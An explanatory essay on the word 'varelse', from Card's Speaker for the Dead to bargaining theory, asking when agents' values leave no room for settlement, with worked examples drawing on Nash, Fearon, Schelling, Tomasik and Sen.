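# Varelse: agents whose values allow no compromise, and whether any exist

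## What does "varelse" mean, and where does the idea come from?

*Varelse* is an ordinary Swedish word for a creature or living being. Orson Scott Card used it in his science fiction novel *Speaker for the Dead* (1986) for aliens with whom humans cannot converse. Some people have since used the word informally for a different case, an agent whose values allow no compromise with ours, however well each side understands the other.

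These two senses are easy to confuse, but whether we can talk to a creature doesn't determine whether its wants conflict with ours. A creature that speaks perfect English may want the one thing we cannot give it, while one that nobody can talk to may want nothing that we want. The later sense has no founding text or school of thought, but the questions behind it are much older than the word. Game theorists, philosophers and students of war have studied, under other names, whether two sets of values can conflict so completely that no deal between their holders is possible, and whether anyone or anything actually has such values.

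### Card's scale of strangers

The novel takes place about three thousand years after humans destroyed the "buggers", the only other intelligent species they had met. Ender Wiggin, who led that war as a boy, is still alive because he has travelled at near light speed, and he now teaches on the planet Trondheim under his real first name, Andrew. In one of his classes, a student called Plikt recites a scale of foreignness that Ender's sister Valentine published under the name "Demosthenes".

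| Word | Meaning in Swedish | Whom it covers in the novel |
|---|---|---|
| utlänning | foreigner | a human of our world, from another city or country |
| främling | stranger | a human from another world |
| raman (plural ramen) | not a Swedish word; perhaps from *rå*, "coarse", and *män*, "men" | a stranger of another species whom we recognise as a person |
| varelse | creature, being | the true alien, and all the animals |

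*Book Appreciation* (Rowan, 2011), a short review of the novel in *Self & Society*, gives examples. To an English reader, a German is an utlänning, Princess Leia is a främling, and the less humanlike customers in a *Star Wars* bar are ramen. A koi carp is varelse, and Rowan remarks that we might tame it but would not let it open a bank account.

Ender then adds a fifth word, *djur*, Swedish for "animal", while talking about fear. He tells his students that once they picture the stranger killing someone they value, the stranger's shape stops mattering. "He's varelse then, or worse", a djur, the beast that comes in the night. He asks whether a villager with the only gun would stop to consider if such beasts have a right to live. The fan-written Ender's Game Wiki's *Hierarchy of Foreignness* keeps djur apart from the four tiers and infers that it means a creature without reason or self-awareness.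 That fits badly with Plikt's words, since she has already put all the animals among the varelse. Ender's speech distinguishes the djur by the fact that it is coming to kill you.

Card makes two claims about varelse that are in tension. Plikt says that "with them no conversation is possible". They are alive, but we cannot guess why they act as they do, and if they are intelligent, we cannot know it. In the epigraph to the first chapter, Demosthenes says that whether an alien counts as raman or varelse depends on "the creature judging" and not on the alien itself. She adds that when humans declare a species raman, it is the humans who have reached moral maturity.

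If Demosthenes is right, calling an alien "varelse" means that we have so far failed to understand it, so the word never describes the alien alone. A single real conversation would prove that a creature is raman. But on a strict reading of Card's term, nobody could ever establish that anything is varelse, because the next attempt at conversation might work even after a thousand had failed.

### How the buggers and the piggies change places

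Both of the alien species that Card's humans take for varelse turn out to be ramen. In *Ender's Game*, the earlier novel, an officer named Graff theorizes to Ender that because the buggers communicate by thought, they probably cannot grasp that humans think. Ender replies that "the whole war is because we can't talk to each other" (quoted in the study guide SparkNotes). Graff adds that when a stranger has no way to explain himself, you can't rule out that he means to kill you.

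After the war, Ender publishes *The Hive Queen*, an account of the buggers' side. According to Ender's Game Wiki, the buggers had eventually realised that humans were sentient, regretted their first two invasions and decided to send no more colonists to Earth. They had no way to tell the humans, who destroyed them. By the time Valentine draws up her scale, people call the buggers ramen. One character in *Speaker for the Dead* uses the scale to clear Ender, who knew the buggers "only as varelse" when he killed them. Shmoop, another study guide, objects that people often decide their enemies are not human as an excuse for killing them.

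Humans' view of the piggies, the native species of the planet Lusitania, moves along the scale in both directions. Explorers first take them for animals and correct themselves within days. Soon the piggies speak Portuguese and Stark, the humans' common language, while Pipo, the scientist who knows them best, admits to a talkative piggy named Rooter that he is still struggling with theirs. Then the piggies kill Pipo by cutting him open, and years later they kill his son Libo the same way. The scientists are afraid to ask why, and according to the wiki they begin to see the piggies as varelse. They eventually learn that a piggy who dies this way turns into a tree and enters a "third life". The piggies had meant to honour the two men and did not know that the same treatment would end a human's life. The people who have heard this explanation, at least, see the piggies as ramen again.

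The piggies could hold a conversation the whole time. The humans demoted them when the killings no longer made sense to them, and changed their minds after finding a motive they could understand. Card's definition mentions conversation, but his characters seem to use "varelse" when a stranger does something terrible that they cannot explain.

The label has serious consequences for the species it is applied to. A piggy named Human shouts at Ender that if the piggies are ramen, they get to decide what they need, and "if we are varelse, then you might as well kill us all right now". Shmoop's *Foreignness and the Other Quotes in Speaker for the Dead* calls this one of the few arguments that anyone wins against Ender. In the later books, some explorers from Lusitania wonder whether their own species, humans, is the varelse. Card also includes a harder case in those books, the descolada, which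 Publishers Weekly's *Xenocide* review calls "a possibly sentient virus".

### Jackson's two logics

Patrick Thaddeus Jackson, a professor of international studies who had taught the novel many times, came to think that the scale mixes two things. He explained why in *Communities and otherness* (2012), on the blog Duck of Minerva.

Jackson argues that utlänning and främling differ only in the size of the larger group to which both parties belong. As long as that group matters to them, they relate in the same way whether it fills one planet or many. The same pattern holds for the towns of a nation or the staff of an organisation. Jackson calls such a group a categorical community. When its members quarrel, they have the special option of appealing to the larger group, with words such as "we have our differences, but the nation needs us now".

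Ramen cannot do that, because they share nothing except the ability to deal with one another. They have to negotiate case by case and rely on precedent, much as international relations scholars imagine states do. With varelse there is no community of any kind. Jackson therefore counts three relations instead of Card's four, and two logics: scale for utlänning and främling, and recognition for raman and varelse.

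He offers these as ideal types and expects actual communities to mix them. A categorical community can also collapse if one member does something so unacceptable that the others see it as the act of an inhuman alien. That member can then go straight from neighbour to varelse, even though they are no harder to talk to than before. Ender describes the same change in his speech about the djur.

In an aside, Jackson attributes to Card a general theory that "understanding makes conflict evaporate", and says he is not so sure. He suggests that diplomacy between ramen could consist of an exchange of gunfire, as long as each side thinks of the other as an actor rather than a natural force. On this view, two species could fully recognise each other as persons and still be permanently at war. Card's plots are not evidence against this, because he wrote both of his great misunderstandings so that the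 causes would be forgivable.

### From "cannot talk" to "cannot compromise"

Jackson's doubt allows for the later sense of the word, in which a creature could explain its aims with complete clarity and the aims themselves could still rule out a deal. If understanding always ended conflict, any alien that nobody could make a deal with would have to be one that nobody understood, and one word would do for both.

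Card came close to this himself. In a passage from *Speaker for the Dead* that appears in Shmoop's *Warfare Quotes in Speaker for the Dead*, a character defends the old war: as long as the buggers seemed determined to destroy humankind, its leader had no choice but to fight. That defence rests on what the buggers wanted, and language does not come into it. (They turned out not to want it, so a good deal rests on "seemed".)

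*A Two-Step Framework for Interspecies Relations* (2024), an anonymous Artificial Anthology blog post, ties Card's line to the capacity for moral communication, so a species that spoke fluently but had no grasp of morality would presumably count as varelse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, wrote the first-contact novella *Three Worlds Collide* to illustrate some points about the nature of morality. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, a species much more powerful than humanity announces that it intends to alter humanity at a fundamental level. The humans understand the announcement but don't want to be altered.

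A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, under *What is human morals and metamorals?*, expresses the idea most directly, though without using Card's word. The commenter imagines an alien whose values include disrespecting everyone else's, and concludes that when two sets of values are incompatible "to this degree", one eventually has to say "my own values take precedence over yours". The commenter doesn't specify what degree of incompatibility justifies this, and doing so requires a few definitions.

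### Agents, values and settlements

An *agent* is anything, such as a person or a wolf, that chooses actions based on what it wants and believes. An agent's *values* are the things it cares about for their own sake. Its *preferences* are its rankings of one thing above another, which depend on both its values and its beliefs. Two villagers who care only about the village's safety may have opposite preferences about a dam if one of them thinks it will burst.

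A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number, which is the average of the numbers for the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ana fishes for a living, and her numbers are 10 for having a lake to herself, 7 for having half of it and 0 for having none. A fair coin toss for the whole lake then has an expected number of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. That is less than 7, so she would rather have half the lake for certain. If the coin gave her a 70% chance of winning, she would like the two options equally, because 0.7 × 10 = 7.

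The numbers represent only Ana's willingness to take such gambles. Multiplying them all by ten, or adding three to each, would not change her choices. So a 7 for Ana and a 7 for someone else don't show that the two people care equally.

A *settlement* is an arrangement that each side prefers to conflict, whether or not they agree about what is good. Suppose Ana's neighbour Bo values the lake exactly as she does. Each has an even chance of winning a fight over it, and fighting would reduce the outcome's value by 1 for each of them, whoever won. Fighting is then worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each. Half the lake is worth 7 to each, so splitting it evenly is a settlement, even if they dislike each other or disagree about who deserves the lake. If half the lake were worth only 3 to Bo, he would rather fight, and an even split would no longer be a settlement, though some other arrangement might be.

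The essayist Brian Tomasik (2013) argues in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that agents with different values who compete for power may both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. A varelse, in the later sense, would be an agent for whom compromise never has this advantage.

### Three tests

We can apply three separate tests to any two agents. They pass the test of understanding if each can work out what the other wants and believes. They pass the test of agreement if, with enough talk and thought, they would come to rank outcomes the same way. They pass the test of settlement if some arrangement exists that both prefer to conflict, even if they never agree.

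No understanding is possible with Card's varelse, whereas varelse in the later sense are agents with whom no settlement is possible. The later kind must also disagree with us about values, since two agents who ranked every outcome alike would have little to fight about except the facts. But many agents disagree about values and still get along. Two congregations might own one church building, each convinced that the other's worship is a grave error. After generations of argument they know each other's doctrines thoroughly, and neither is going to convert. One holds its service at nine and the other at eleven, because both prefer this to a lawsuit. The LessWrong commenter's alien might be no harder to live with, since a being that has no respect for our values may still prefer a truce to a war.

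The buggers and the humans failed to understand each other, yet by the end of the story's second war there was a settlement both would have accepted. The buggers had decided to stay away from Earth, as the humans wanted, but neither side could propose it. Two parties can therefore fail to reach a settlement even when one exists. Rowan points to a related obstacle in the dealings with the piggies, which is that negotiating a treaty requires the other side to have the idea of a treaty, with everything it implies, and a foreign culture may not.

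Now suppose two agents understand each other perfectly, but one cares only that a certain forest survives and the other cares only that it burns. Neither cares what else it would lose in a fight. Anything that makes the forest more likely to survive is good for one and bad for the other, so neither has anything to offer, however long they talk.

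## When do two agents' preferences leave no room for a bargain?

Two agents have no room for a bargain when no available deal would leave both better off than having no deal. They may want exactly opposite things, as when one wants a forest to survive and the other wants it to burn. Or one may be strong enough to have no reason to deal, whatever they each want. Bargaining theory gives fairly exact conditions for both cases.

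### The bargaining range

The *disagreement outcome* is what each side gets if they reach no settlement. It might be a war, a lawsuit or going separate ways, and it is often a gamble because nobody knows who would win. The *bargaining range* is the set of available settlements that both sides prefer to the disagreement outcome. If d is the disagreement outcome and u_A and u_B are the utility functions of agents A and B, a settlement x lies in the range when u_A(x) > u_A(d) and u_B(x) > u_B(d).

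A settlement can also be a gamble, an idea the mathematician John Nash made a basic part of bargaining theory. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumes that two people who could agree on either of two deals could also agree to a lottery between them, at any odds they like. He then works out which deal two equally skilled bargainers would choose. He considers only cases in which both could gain, so he takes for granted that the bargaining range isn't empty.

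Suppose a forester wants 100 units of land as forest, a farmer wants the same land as farmland, and each side's utility is proportional to the land it gets. If they fight, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the war ruins 20 units, so the winner gets 80 and the loser gets nothing. War is therefore worth ½ × 80 = 40 units to each. The forester prefers a split to war if it gives the forest more than 40 units. The farmer prefers a split to war if it leaves more than 40 units for farming, which means fewer than 60 for the forest. Both are therefore better off with any split that gives the forest between 40 and 60 units than with war.

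The political scientist James Fearon (1995) generalised this arithmetic in *Rationalist explanations for war*, arguing that rational states will almost always have some settlement that both prefer to a costly and risky fight. He represents each possible division by state A's share, from 0 to 1. State A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and its opponent, B, c_A and c_B respectively. If both states judge gambles by their average result, both prefer every division between p − c_A and p + c_B to war. In the land example, p is 0.5 and each side's cost is 0.1, its half of the ruined land, so the range again runs from 0.4 to 0.6.

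Fearon measures the costs of war relative to what each state would gain by winning. Two states that care little about the prize have high costs in this sense, even if the war would do hardly any damage. By the same reasoning, an agent that cares enormously about the prize has very low costs, and its bargaining range is narrow.

The range also depends on how each side feels about risk. Suppose each extra unit of land matters less than the one before, so that utility is the square root of the number of units. Winning the war is then worth √80, about 8.94, and an even chance of winning is worth half of that, about 4.47, which is also the utility of 20 units (√20). Each side would accept anything above 20 units rather than fight, so the range widens to all splits between 20 and 80. An agent like this is *risk-averse*, meaning it prefers a certain amount to a gamble with the same average.

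A wider range isn't necessarily good for the agent who widens it. If only the forester is risk-averse, the range runs from 20 to 60, and every newly acceptable split gives the forester less than 40. Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' utility gains, gives the forester about 38 units here, compared with 50 when neither side is risk-averse. Risk aversion generally hurts a bargainer in this way when the parties are bargaining over outcomes that involve no risk. But Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that it isn't always a disadvantage when the deal itself may be a gamble. If an agreement could leave one party worse off than no agreement, that party may get better terms by being more risk-averse.

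Some agents like risk. Suppose utility is the square of the number of units, so that 100 units are worth four times as much as 50. Each side then values the war as much as getting about 57 units for certain, so no split of the 100 units can satisfy both. But both would prefer tossing a coin for all the land to fighting a war, because the winner would get 100 units instead of 80.

| Utility of x units | Sure amount as good as war | Splits both prefer to war (units of forest) | Lotteries for all the land that both prefer to war (forester's chance) |
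|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 20 units | 20 to 80 | about 45% to 55% |
| x | 40 units | 40 to 60 | 40% to 60% |
| x² | about 57 units | none | 32% to 68% |

People sometimes settle disputes by lottery. Fearon mentions that Mafia bosses have apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. His own result assumes that states don't like gambling on war. He doubts that many leaders have liked it, and names Hitler as a possible exception. Even for leaders like that, a lottery is better than fighting if one is available, both sides would honour it, and fighting would destroy something both want.

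### Exact opposition

The forester and the farmer both want the land not to be ruined. An arsonist in the farmer's place would care only that as little forest as possible remains. War would then leave an average of 40 units of forest, since none remain if the arsonist wins and 80 remain if the forester wins. If utilities again grow in proportion, the forester wants a settlement with more than 40 units and the arsonist wants one with fewer. The 20 units that the war ruins no longer give them a reason to settle, because the arsonist counts the damage as a gain.

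These two agents have *strictly opposed preferences*: whatever one ranks higher, the other ranks lower, gambles included. A short theorem describes every such pair.

**Theorem.** Suppose A and B rank gambles by expected utility, with utility functions u_A and u_B, and neither is indifferent to everything. Then u_B = −a·u_A + b for some numbers a > 0 and b if and only if there are no gambles p and q such that both agents prefer p to q.

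**Proof.** For any two gambles p and q, going from q to p changes A's utility by some amount s and B's by some amount t. We can draw this change as an arrow that goes s to the right and t upwards. Going back from p to q reverses the arrow. If a weighted coin decides which of two changes happens, the resulting arrow is the weighted average of their arrows.

Suppose two of these arrows did not lie along the same line. By reversing and averaging them, we could make an arrow in any direction, including one that points up and to the right. That arrow would be a change that both agents prefer. So if no such change exists, all the arrows lie along one line. The line isn't horizontal, because then B would be indifferent to everything, and it isn't vertical, because then A would be. It doesn't slope upwards either, since following it upwards would please both. It must slope downwards, which means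 that t = −a·s for one fixed positive number a. Comparing every gamble with the same starting point then gives u_B = −a·u_A + b. In the other direction, if this equation holds, anything that raises u_A lowers u_B, so the two never prefer the same change. ∎

For each point A gains, B loses exactly a points, and the number a has to be the same for every outcome. The size of a doesn't measure which agent cares more, since the scale of each agent's numbers is arbitrary.

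A difference in attitudes to risk is enough to break this condition. Suppose the arsonist still judges gambles by the average amount of forest left, but the forester is risk-averse, with square-root utility. They still rank every definite amount of forest in opposite orders. But rather than fight, the forester would now accept any guaranteed amount above 20 units, and the arsonist would accept any below 40. They could agree on 30, which leaves less forest than a war would on average and frees the forester from the risk of losing everything. To be strictly opposed to this forester, the arsonist would have to like risk exactly as much as the forester dislikes it.

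Game theorists know the same condition from *zero-sum games*, in which one player's gain always equals the other's loss. They call a two-player game *strictly competitive* if any change in how the two play that helps one player hurts the other. For decades, writers disagreed about whether this was a broader class of games than the zero-sum ones. *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2009) points out that the economist Robert Aumann and several textbooks had claimed that the two classes were the same, apart from the scales used for the players' utilities. It also notes that nobody had published a proof of this claim, and provides two.

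Adler and colleagues proved a harder result than the theorem above, which they treat as the easy case. In the theorem, the agents may compare any gambles, but in a game each player randomises alone, so some gambles are impossible. For example, if two players each choose heads or tails by tossing separate coins, they can't produce a gamble in which both show heads half the time and both show tails the other half. With fewer gambles to compare, the players have fewer chances to discover a shared preference, so the proof had to rule out the possibility that some strictly competitive games aren't zero-sum.

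If two players' preferences are strictly competitive, so that any change of strategies that helps one hurts the other, their payoffs are exactly opposed after rescaling. One proof rescales both players' payoffs to run from 0 to 1, with one player's scale reversed so that perfect opposition would make the two tables of numbers identical. If the tables differed, the players could mix their strategies so that one of them was indifferent between the mixture and the entry where the tables differ most. By strict competition, the other would have to be indifferent too. A weighted average of the differences would then equal the largest difference, which is impossible because the average includes an entry where the difference is zero.

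Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) later extended the result to a wider class of games in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*. They also warn that players can be opposed over every definite outcome but not over gambles, as happened with the risk-averse forester. So even if two agents rank all the outcomes in opposite orders, we still need to know how they'd choose between gambles to tell whether they could bargain.

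If two agents are strictly opposed, no disagreement outcome, however terrible, will give them a bargaining range. The reverse doesn't hold. Agents whose preferences aren't strictly opposed will both prefer some gamble to some other gamble, but the disagreement outcome may already be one that nothing improves on for both. (This can't happen if there are finitely many outcomes, the parties could agree on any of them, and the conflict might end in any of them. They could then always shift a little probability in a direction that both like.)

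### When one side can take everything

If the forester faces the original farmer again, but is certain to win and the war would ruin nothing, war would give the forester all 100 units. No settlement would give the forester more, so the bargaining range is empty, even though both sides have the same values as when they could have agreed on any split between 40 and 60.

The forester's certain victory leaves no bargaining range only because the fighting itself also does the forester no harm. When fighting harms neither side and utility grows in proportion to land, there is no bargaining range whatever the odds. At even odds, for example, each side expects 50 units from war and would accept no less. Risk-averse agents would still settle at even odds, because each would give up some land to avoid the gamble. A certain winner faces no gamble, so risk aversion gives it no reason to settle.

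Suppose the war ruins 20 units again. If the forester wins with probability p, the range runs from 80p to 80p + 20 units of forest. A forester with a 90% chance of winning would want more than 72 units, and the farmer would concede up to 92. Even a forester who is sure to win gets only 80 units by fighting, and would do better to take 90 in a treaty. Greater power moves the range in the stronger side's favour but doesn't close it, as long as a war would ruin something.

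Writing about the Cold War, the economist Thomas Schelling notes in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that "with enough military force a country may not need to bargain", and adds that how much is enough depends on what the opponent has. But force can only get what requires no cooperation. If the forester needs the farmer to explain how the drainage works, even a certain victory without losses doesn't provide the explanation, so they again have something to negotiate about.

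A weaker side can also reopen the range if it can do damage. Suppose the farmer is bound to lose but could salt 10 units of the land on the way out. The forester would now get only 90 units by fighting, and should prefer to let the farmer keep five. Schelling calls this power to hurt a form of bargaining power. He thinks it works only if the two sides' interests are not absolutely opposed, because each must want something more than to hurt the other. If the farmer wanted the land salted anyway, the threat would be useless because a promise to hold back would be worthless.

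Threats show that a settlement can be better than the disagreement outcome and still be a bad deal. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes one person who cares a lot about animals and another who doesn't. The second threatens to mistreat many animals unless the first hands over resources. Complying may be better for the first person than having the threat carried out, so there is a bargaining range. But the first person would have been better off if the second had never been around.

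An agent that refuses every offer might have values strictly opposed to ours, or it might just be much stronger than we are. We could tell which by giving it something to lose in a fight. If it then became willing to deal, its values weren't strictly opposed to ours, because a strictly opposed agent would refuse no matter how much it stood to lose.

### Tomasik's case for compromise

Tomasik applies the same ideas to groups that compete to impose their values on the future. In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning a race to build the first artificial general intelligence, and the winner decides everything. If each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, the race has an expected value of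 50 for each.

Tomasik then suggests a compromise. The welfarists would get rid of 60% of the wild animals that suffer, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that no larger animal depends on. They would keep some of everything, because the ecologists value diversity. He guesses that each side might rate this guaranteed outcome at about 60, which is better than an average of 50.

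Both sides gain from a compromise because each gives up what matters less to it. Tomasik expects this whenever two sets of values "are not complete polar opposites", but an example in one of his own footnotes shows that this is slightly too broad. One agent wants as many paperclips as possible, and another wants as many staples as possible. Neither minds risk, and no object counts as both. If the first has a two-thirds chance of winning everything, it is indifferent between taking that chance and getting two thirds of the resources for certain. Its rival is likewise indifferent between a one-third chance of winning everything and a certain third. The two agents aren't polar opposites, since neither would want the metal to go to waste, but they gain nothing by compromising.

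They need some further reason to compromise. Fighting may destroy things, as it does in the land example but not in Tomasik's race. The agents may have diminishing returns, so that the first half of the resources matters more to them than the second. Or they may want different resources. Tomasik points out that paperclip makers need planets for metal, while agents running simulated minds need stars for energy, so they could trade planets for stars even if both are indifferent to risk.

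Nash gives a small example of this last kind of trade. Bill owns five objects and Jack owns four, and both want all nine, so for any single object, one person's gain is the other's loss. But Bill's book is worth 2 to Bill and 4 to Jack, while Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack. In Nash's solution, Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, and both are better off. Agents can disagree about who should get each object and still agree on how to divide all of them.

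Tomasik also discusses agents who wouldn't benefit from compromise. Someone who believes that a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size would rather have a 50% chance of getting all the matter in the universe than get half of it for certain. He thinks such agents are rare. These agents, in the last row of the table, would refuse to split anything but would accept a lottery in place of a destructive war. If fighting wastes no resources, it is already the lottery they want, so they gain nothing from a deal.

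In Tomasik's compromises, the stronger side gets more. In his example, ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a race against welfarists, who have a 20% chance. With a particular curve for the possible compromises, the Nash bargaining solution gives them about 88 and 34, instead of the 80 and 20 they'd expect from the race. Tomasik concedes that "might makes right" in such bargains and says there seems to be no way around it. A group with almost no chance of winning therefore has little protection. The compromise also depends on both sides keeping to it, which may be hard to arrange once the winner has no rivals left.

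### Is exact opposition too rare to matter?

One might argue that strict opposition requires such an exact match that it never occurs. Suppose all, half or none of a forest could survive. The forester rates all of it at 1 and none of it at 0, and the arsonist does the reverse. If the forester rates half the forest at 0.6, the arsonist must rate it at exactly 0.4 for the two to be strictly opposed. At 0.41 or 0.39, there is some gamble between all and none that both consider better than half the forest, or both consider worse. If we picked the arsonist's number at random, the chance of getting exactly 0.4 would be zero. With more outcomes, more numbers would have to match.

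This is mathematically correct, but it requires at least three outcomes that matter. If the forest can only survive or burn, any two agents who prefer different outcomes are strictly opposed. Real disputes nearly always have more than two possible outcomes, though the parties may see only two.

A bigger problem is that nobody draws values at random. An exact opposite is only one point among infinitely many, but it's easy to describe as someone's utility function with a minus sign in front. Anyone who designs a two-player game such as chess deliberately gives the players opposite goals. An agent whose only aim was for an enemy to fail would also have preferences opposite to that enemy's, and that kind of spite is a value people recognise. Exact opposition would be extremely unlikely if values were random, but we can infer little from that about how often it arises from other causes.

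Strict opposition usually covers only part of what the agents want. Two chess players have strictly opposed preferences about who wins, but neither wants the roof to fall in during the game. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) calls pure conflict "a special case" that would arise in a war of complete extermination but not in other wars, because enemies nearly always share an interest in avoiding some of the damage. In a later preface, he recalls that John Strachey, a Marxist economist who had become Britain's defence minister, told him that before reading the book he had thought of enemies' common interests as separate from their conflict.

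Schelling was writing about human beings, who want to stay alive and keep what they have. His observation is good evidence that strict opposition is rare among states, but weaker evidence that it is rare among agents in general, because an agent need not care about its own survival.

Even if strict opposition never occurs, agents may come so close to it that the difference hardly matters. Suppose again that utilities grow in proportion, but that the arsonist also likes farmland a little, valuing each unit a hundredth as much as a unit of forest removed. The preferences are no longer strictly opposed, so the theorem no longer rules out a bargain. The forester still wants more than 40 units of forest, but the arsonist would now accept up to about 40.2, because a settlement saves some farmland that the war would ruin. If each side lost the equivalent of a tenth of a unit of forest in drawing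 up and monitoring a treaty, it wouldn't be worth making.

Forethought finds a related problem among agents who aren't hostile. It considers moral views in which value grows in proportion to resources, without limit, and only one very particular use of those resources is best. People with two different views of this kind have little to offer each other unless some "hybrid" use satisfies both. Forethought adds that similar views can be harder to reconcile than dissimilar ones. Two people who both think worship matters most, but who worship different gods, may have less to trade with each other than either has with someone who mostly cares about the environment.

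These agents are still much easier to deal with than the arsonist. Forethought asks whether trade would improve on a situation in which each view peacefully keeps its own share. The two worshippers may have nothing to trade, but both would lose if they fought over the temple and burned it down, so they have good reason to keep the peace. The arsonist would lose almost nothing by fighting.

The value of a small shared interest also depends on how much of it there is to satisfy. Suppose the forester also owns 1,000 units of desert, where crops will grow but trees won't, and which the arsonist couldn't take by force. Farming all that desert would be worth as much to the arsonist as removing 10 units of forest. If the forester offers this, the top of the range rises from 40.2 units of forest to about 50, and a treaty becomes well worth the trouble, even though the arsonist cares no more about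 farmland than before. We may therefore be unable to bargain with an agent close to our opposite at one time but able to later, if we come to control enough of some minor thing it wants. This never works with an exact opposite, because we share no interests with it, even minor ones.

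## What kinds of values set agents against each other?

Agents with very different values may never get in each other's way. A beekeeper who wants honey and a grower who wants apples both do better as neighbours, because the bees pollinate the trees. But two agents who want the same thing may go to war over it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, the philosopher Immanuel Kant gives the example of Francis I of France, who pledged to the Emperor Charles V that he wanted whatever Charles wanted, when both of them wanted Milan.

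Kant was arguing against philosophers who based a universal moral law on the fact that everyone desires happiness. He thought such a law would produce "the extreme opposite of harmony", because each person desires their own happiness. Francis and Charles both want Milan, but each wants it for himself, so they rank Francis having it and Charles having it in opposite orders. If both had wanted good government for Milan, they could have quarrelled only about how to provide it.

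To tell whether two agents' values conflict, we therefore need to know what each agent's aims require of the other, rather than how similar their values are. Some kinds of aim leave much more room for a settlement than others.

### Appetite and rank

Suppose two herders share a well that gives 20 barrels of water a day. If each herd needs 8 barrels, there is enough for both. If each herd needs 12 and dies on anything less, no way of sharing the water saves both. Fighting might crack the well and waste 4 barrels a day, but the winner would still have 16, more than enough. The herders could draw lots instead, but if they are evenly matched and care only about their herds, they have no reason to prefer a lottery to a fight, because both give them the same chance of winning. Another 4 barrels a day from somewhere else would end the dispute.

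No increase in supply would permanently satisfy an agent with an unlimited appetite. But such an agent may still agree to a compromise, as the forester and the farmer could when war would ruin some of the land.

Rank is harder to share. If two singers each care only about being the better of the two, whatever improves one's chances worsens the other's, and they have nothing to trade. They can bargain if they also care about money. They might also agree to compete for different titles, or help each other overtake a third singer who is ahead of both.

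A deal is usually possible with an agent that wants to dominate others, because it needs them alive to obey it. The terms, such as paying tribute, might be dreadful for its victims, but both sides may still prefer them to war.

### Ill will

An agent bears *ill will* if it counts another's gains as losses of its own. Suppose A gets x and B gets y. A's utility is x − s·y and B's is y − t·x, where s and t measure the strength of A's and B's ill will. If s is 0.5, A would give up as much as half a unit to make B lose one.

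By the theorem on strict opposition, A and B are exactly opposed if B's utility is a negative multiple of A's, plus a constant. Multiplying A's utility, x − s·y, by −a gives −a·x + a·s·y. This matches B's utility, y − t·x, only if a = t and a·s = 1, so A and B are exactly opposed when s·t = 1. They needn't hate each other equally, since s = 2 and t = 0.5 also meet this condition.

We can add ill will to the dispute between the forester and the farmer. A war between them would be evenly matched and would ruin 20 of the 100 units of land. In this table, the ill will is equally strong on both sides.

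| s and t | Splits both prefer to war (units of forest) | Value of war to each | Value of an even split to each | Value of ruining all the land to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 to 60 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 47 to 53 | 20 | 25 | 0 |
| 1 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | none | −40 | −50 | 0 |

When s and t are both 1, each side cares only about how far ahead of the other it is. War, an even split and total ruin all leave them level on average, so they are indifferent between the three. When s and t are both 2, both sides prefer war to an even split, and ruining all the land to war, so they could strike a bargain to destroy everything together.

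The same thing happens whenever s·t is above 1. A welcomes a change only if x rises by more than s times the rise in y, and B only if y rises by more than t times the rise in x. A change in which both gain can please both only if A's gain is larger than s·t times itself, which requires s·t to be below 1. A change in which both lose can please both only if A's loss is smaller than s·t times itself, which requires s·t to be above 1. In that case some combination of losses, which may have to be unequal, will please both, and anyone who cared about the two agents would hope they failed to agree on it. Kant quotes a satirical poem about a married couple bent on going to ruin, "what he wishes, she wishes also", and two agents who hate each other this much have the same sort of harmony.

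One-sided hatred never produces exact opposition. If the farmer bears no ill will, t is zero, so s·t is zero however large s is. With s at 2, any split that gives the forester between about 53 and 60 units is still better for both sides than war. As the forester's hatred grows, the bottom of this range rises towards 60 but never reaches it. A farmer who bears no ill will can therefore always find terms that the forester prefers to war, though those terms reward the forester's hatred.

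### Meddlesome preferences

A *meddlesome preference* is a preference about how others live among themselves. The classic study is economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). Sen considers private choices that society should leave to you even if most of your neighbours want to interfere, such as the colour of your walls or whether you sleep on your back.

His best-known example involves a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes, and two men called Prude and Lewd. Prude would most like nobody to read it. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it.

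Futility Closet's *The Liberal Paradox* (2020) goes through the steps. Prude should decide whether he reads the book or nobody does, and he prefers that nobody does. Lewd should decide whether he reads it or nobody does, and he prefers to read it. So Lewd gets the book, but both men would have preferred Prude to have it. If society also respects that shared preference, its ranking is circular, as Econlib points out: nobody reading beats Prude reading, which beats Lewd reading, which beats nobody reading.

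Sen proved that the problem is general. No rule for making society's choices can meet three conditions at once. The rule must work whatever preferences people happen to have. It must never choose one option if everyone prefers another that is available (the *Pareto principle*, hence "Paretian" in Sen's title). And it must give at least two people a private matter each, meaning at least one pair of options between which that person's own preference decides.

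Sen's result concerns rules for society, and Prude and Lewd can still make a deal. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agrees not to, and both would prefer this to Lewd reading it. Each would have to give up the right to control his own reading. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed in 1974 that people should be able to waive such rights. Zamora Bonilla, writing on the website Mapping Ignorance, reports that Chung proved in 2019 that individual rights and unanimous preferences can conflict again even under more sophisticated assumptions. In practice, somebody would also have to check that Prude actually read the book.

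The two men can make this deal because each cares what the other reads. If Lewd cared only about reading the book himself, Prude would have to offer him something else, such as money.

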